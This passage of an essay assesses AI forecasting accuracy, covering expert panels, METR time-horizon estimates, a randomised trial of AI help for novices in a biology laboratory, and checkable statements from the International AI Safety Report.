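Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast did much better than a typical individual but showed no advantage over extending the trend, so a panel of experts may add little to that simple method on questions like these.

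### A panel that answers every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in mid-2025 and asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public for new forecasts each month. It sometimes asks the same people a question again, so it can show how their views change, which a single survey can't.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports two rounds of forecasts of how important AI will be by 2040. On its ten-point scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups. Unlike the tournament's participants, both groups had nine months of news to react to between rounds.

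The panel's short-range forecasts have again been too cautious. One question used the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. This is the length of software task, in hours of an expert's work, that the best system can complete 80 per cent of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the public expected 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

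Todd lists other forecasts that were too low. He predicted that AI would score 23 per cent on a programming test called LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, but it reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

The panel's longer-term forecasts will take longer to test. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if they do, expects that agreement around 2050. The institute defines artificial general intelligence as a system that beats top professionals at nearly all their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. This definition is much clearer than most, but the forecast is still about what a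 future panel will think.

The panel's first report blurred that distinction by stating that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The questionnaire had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A member who was certain that progress would be slow, but expected 23 in every 100 colleagues to disagree, would also have answered 23. Readers noticed the error and, in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, thanked the institute for correcting the report and the post. The correction did not change the underlying answers, but anyone who quoted the original sentence had misreported them as the experts' own probability of rapid progress.

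AI systems may soon rival skilled human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks the best language models are close to matching the best human forecasters on social and political questions, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the performance of AI systems on its own benchmark was statistically indistinguishable from that of skilled people. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the new view is consistent with the institute's result.

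### 153 novices in a laboratory

Forecasts of harm are harder to score than forecasts of test results. One of the few good attempts concerns the fear that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

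The tasks imitated the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In a companion study, experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 per cent would succeed with AI and 12 per cent without it.

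If the forecasters had been right, about 21 novices with AI and nine without it would have finished. Only four with AI and five without it did. The forecasters clearly overestimated how well novices with AI would do, because the gap between four and 21 is far too large to be chance. They may not have been far wrong about novices without AI, since the gap between five and nine could easily be chance.

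The trial is weaker evidence about how much AI helped. The forecasts implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. Hong and colleagues pooled results from all the tasks, and their best estimate for a typical task was 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the forecast ratio is still possible. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

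People with AI did get further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded with AI than without it, and 69 per cent of those with AI managed to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. Growing cells proved easier than the researchers had expected, while assembling DNA and producing a virus proved much harder. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

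AI appears to help far more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. A panel that had seen only that result could reasonably have been much more alarmed than one that had seen only the laboratory trial.

The trial tested models from mid-2025, so it can't show what AI can do now. Hong and colleagues also warn against reading it as an estimate of the worst case. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the task harder. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have reason to welcome a reassuring result. The Forum had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before they began.

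### Six statements from the safety reports

The *International AI Safety Report* makes few predictions, so readers can mainly check whether its descriptions were accurate, and for how long. The table lists three statements from the January 2025 edition and three from the February 2026 edition.

| Edition | Statement | How it looks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI can't independently carry out long projects, such as several days of programming or research | Reasonable then, but out of date now that AI solves open research problems in mathematics |
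| 2025 | Current AI systems can't cause a loss of human control | Nothing has contradicted it |
| 2025 | Future progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid | Unscorable, because it allows for every outcome |
| 2026 | AI agents can reliably complete some software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour | The figure had passed three hours by May |
| 2026 | Tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice | The two biology studies support it |
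| 2026 | Developers couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons | The novice trial found no significant help, but it couldn't rule out a moderate amount |

None of the six statements was wrong when it was published. But six statements chosen because they can be checked can't establish an error rate for two long reports, and most of them describe the present, which is easier than predicting the future.

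Both of the report's statements about agents soon understated what AI could do. Writing on the 2025 edition ended on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had achieved far better results than any before on several hard tests. Bengio could only add a note at the front explaining that the rest of the report didn't take these results into account.

His team then decided that a yearly report was too slow, and published two short updates before the second edition. The first, in October 2025, covered capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards. The updates helped, but the half-hour figure was still out of date after about three months. A report can avoid this problem by giving the date and rate of change for each measurement, so that readers can project the trend themselves.

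Experiments can also be out of date by the time they are published. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, which is fast for a study of that size, but the companies had already released newer models. Surveys can take even longer. The report on the December 2024 survey appears to date from September 2026, the same month OpenAI made an announcement about a milestone that the survey's respondents had predicted for around 2054.

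### Which way the errors run

The surveys, the tournament and the panel all expected AI capabilities to progress more slowly than they did. Individuals who made bold public predictions often expected faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five predictions whose deadlines have passed and marks four as missed, including Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five bold predictions chosen by an anonymous site are a very poor sample, but Todd agrees that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and suggests that what they promised within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

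Several of the misses on this list share a cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last. It did, so everyone who expected slower progress was wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons together. Todd also chose to score an 18-month period of unusually fast progress. A review that started from the bold predictions of 2016 might have found more overestimates.

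The evidence on harms is much thinner and doesn't lean the same way. In one experiment, far fewer novices with AI succeeded than the biology forecasters expected, though the forecasters may have been right about how much AI improves a novice's chances. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Many of the tournament's short-range questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen. If there is a bias, it is towards expecting more harm than has appeared so far, but one bad year could change that.

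The two records can differ because harm depends on more than what AI can do. Someone also has to want to cause it, have the materials, and get past any defences. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar point about *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's detailed 2021 scenario. Its technical predictions mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

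Experts have underestimated AI's abilities, so any dangers that depend mainly on ability could arrive sooner than the surveys suggest, leaving governments less time to prepare. This does not necessarily mean that experts have also underestimated how dangerous AI is.

The tournament's next questions will be decided in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the experts gave that a 9 per cent chance and the superforecasters 1 per cent.
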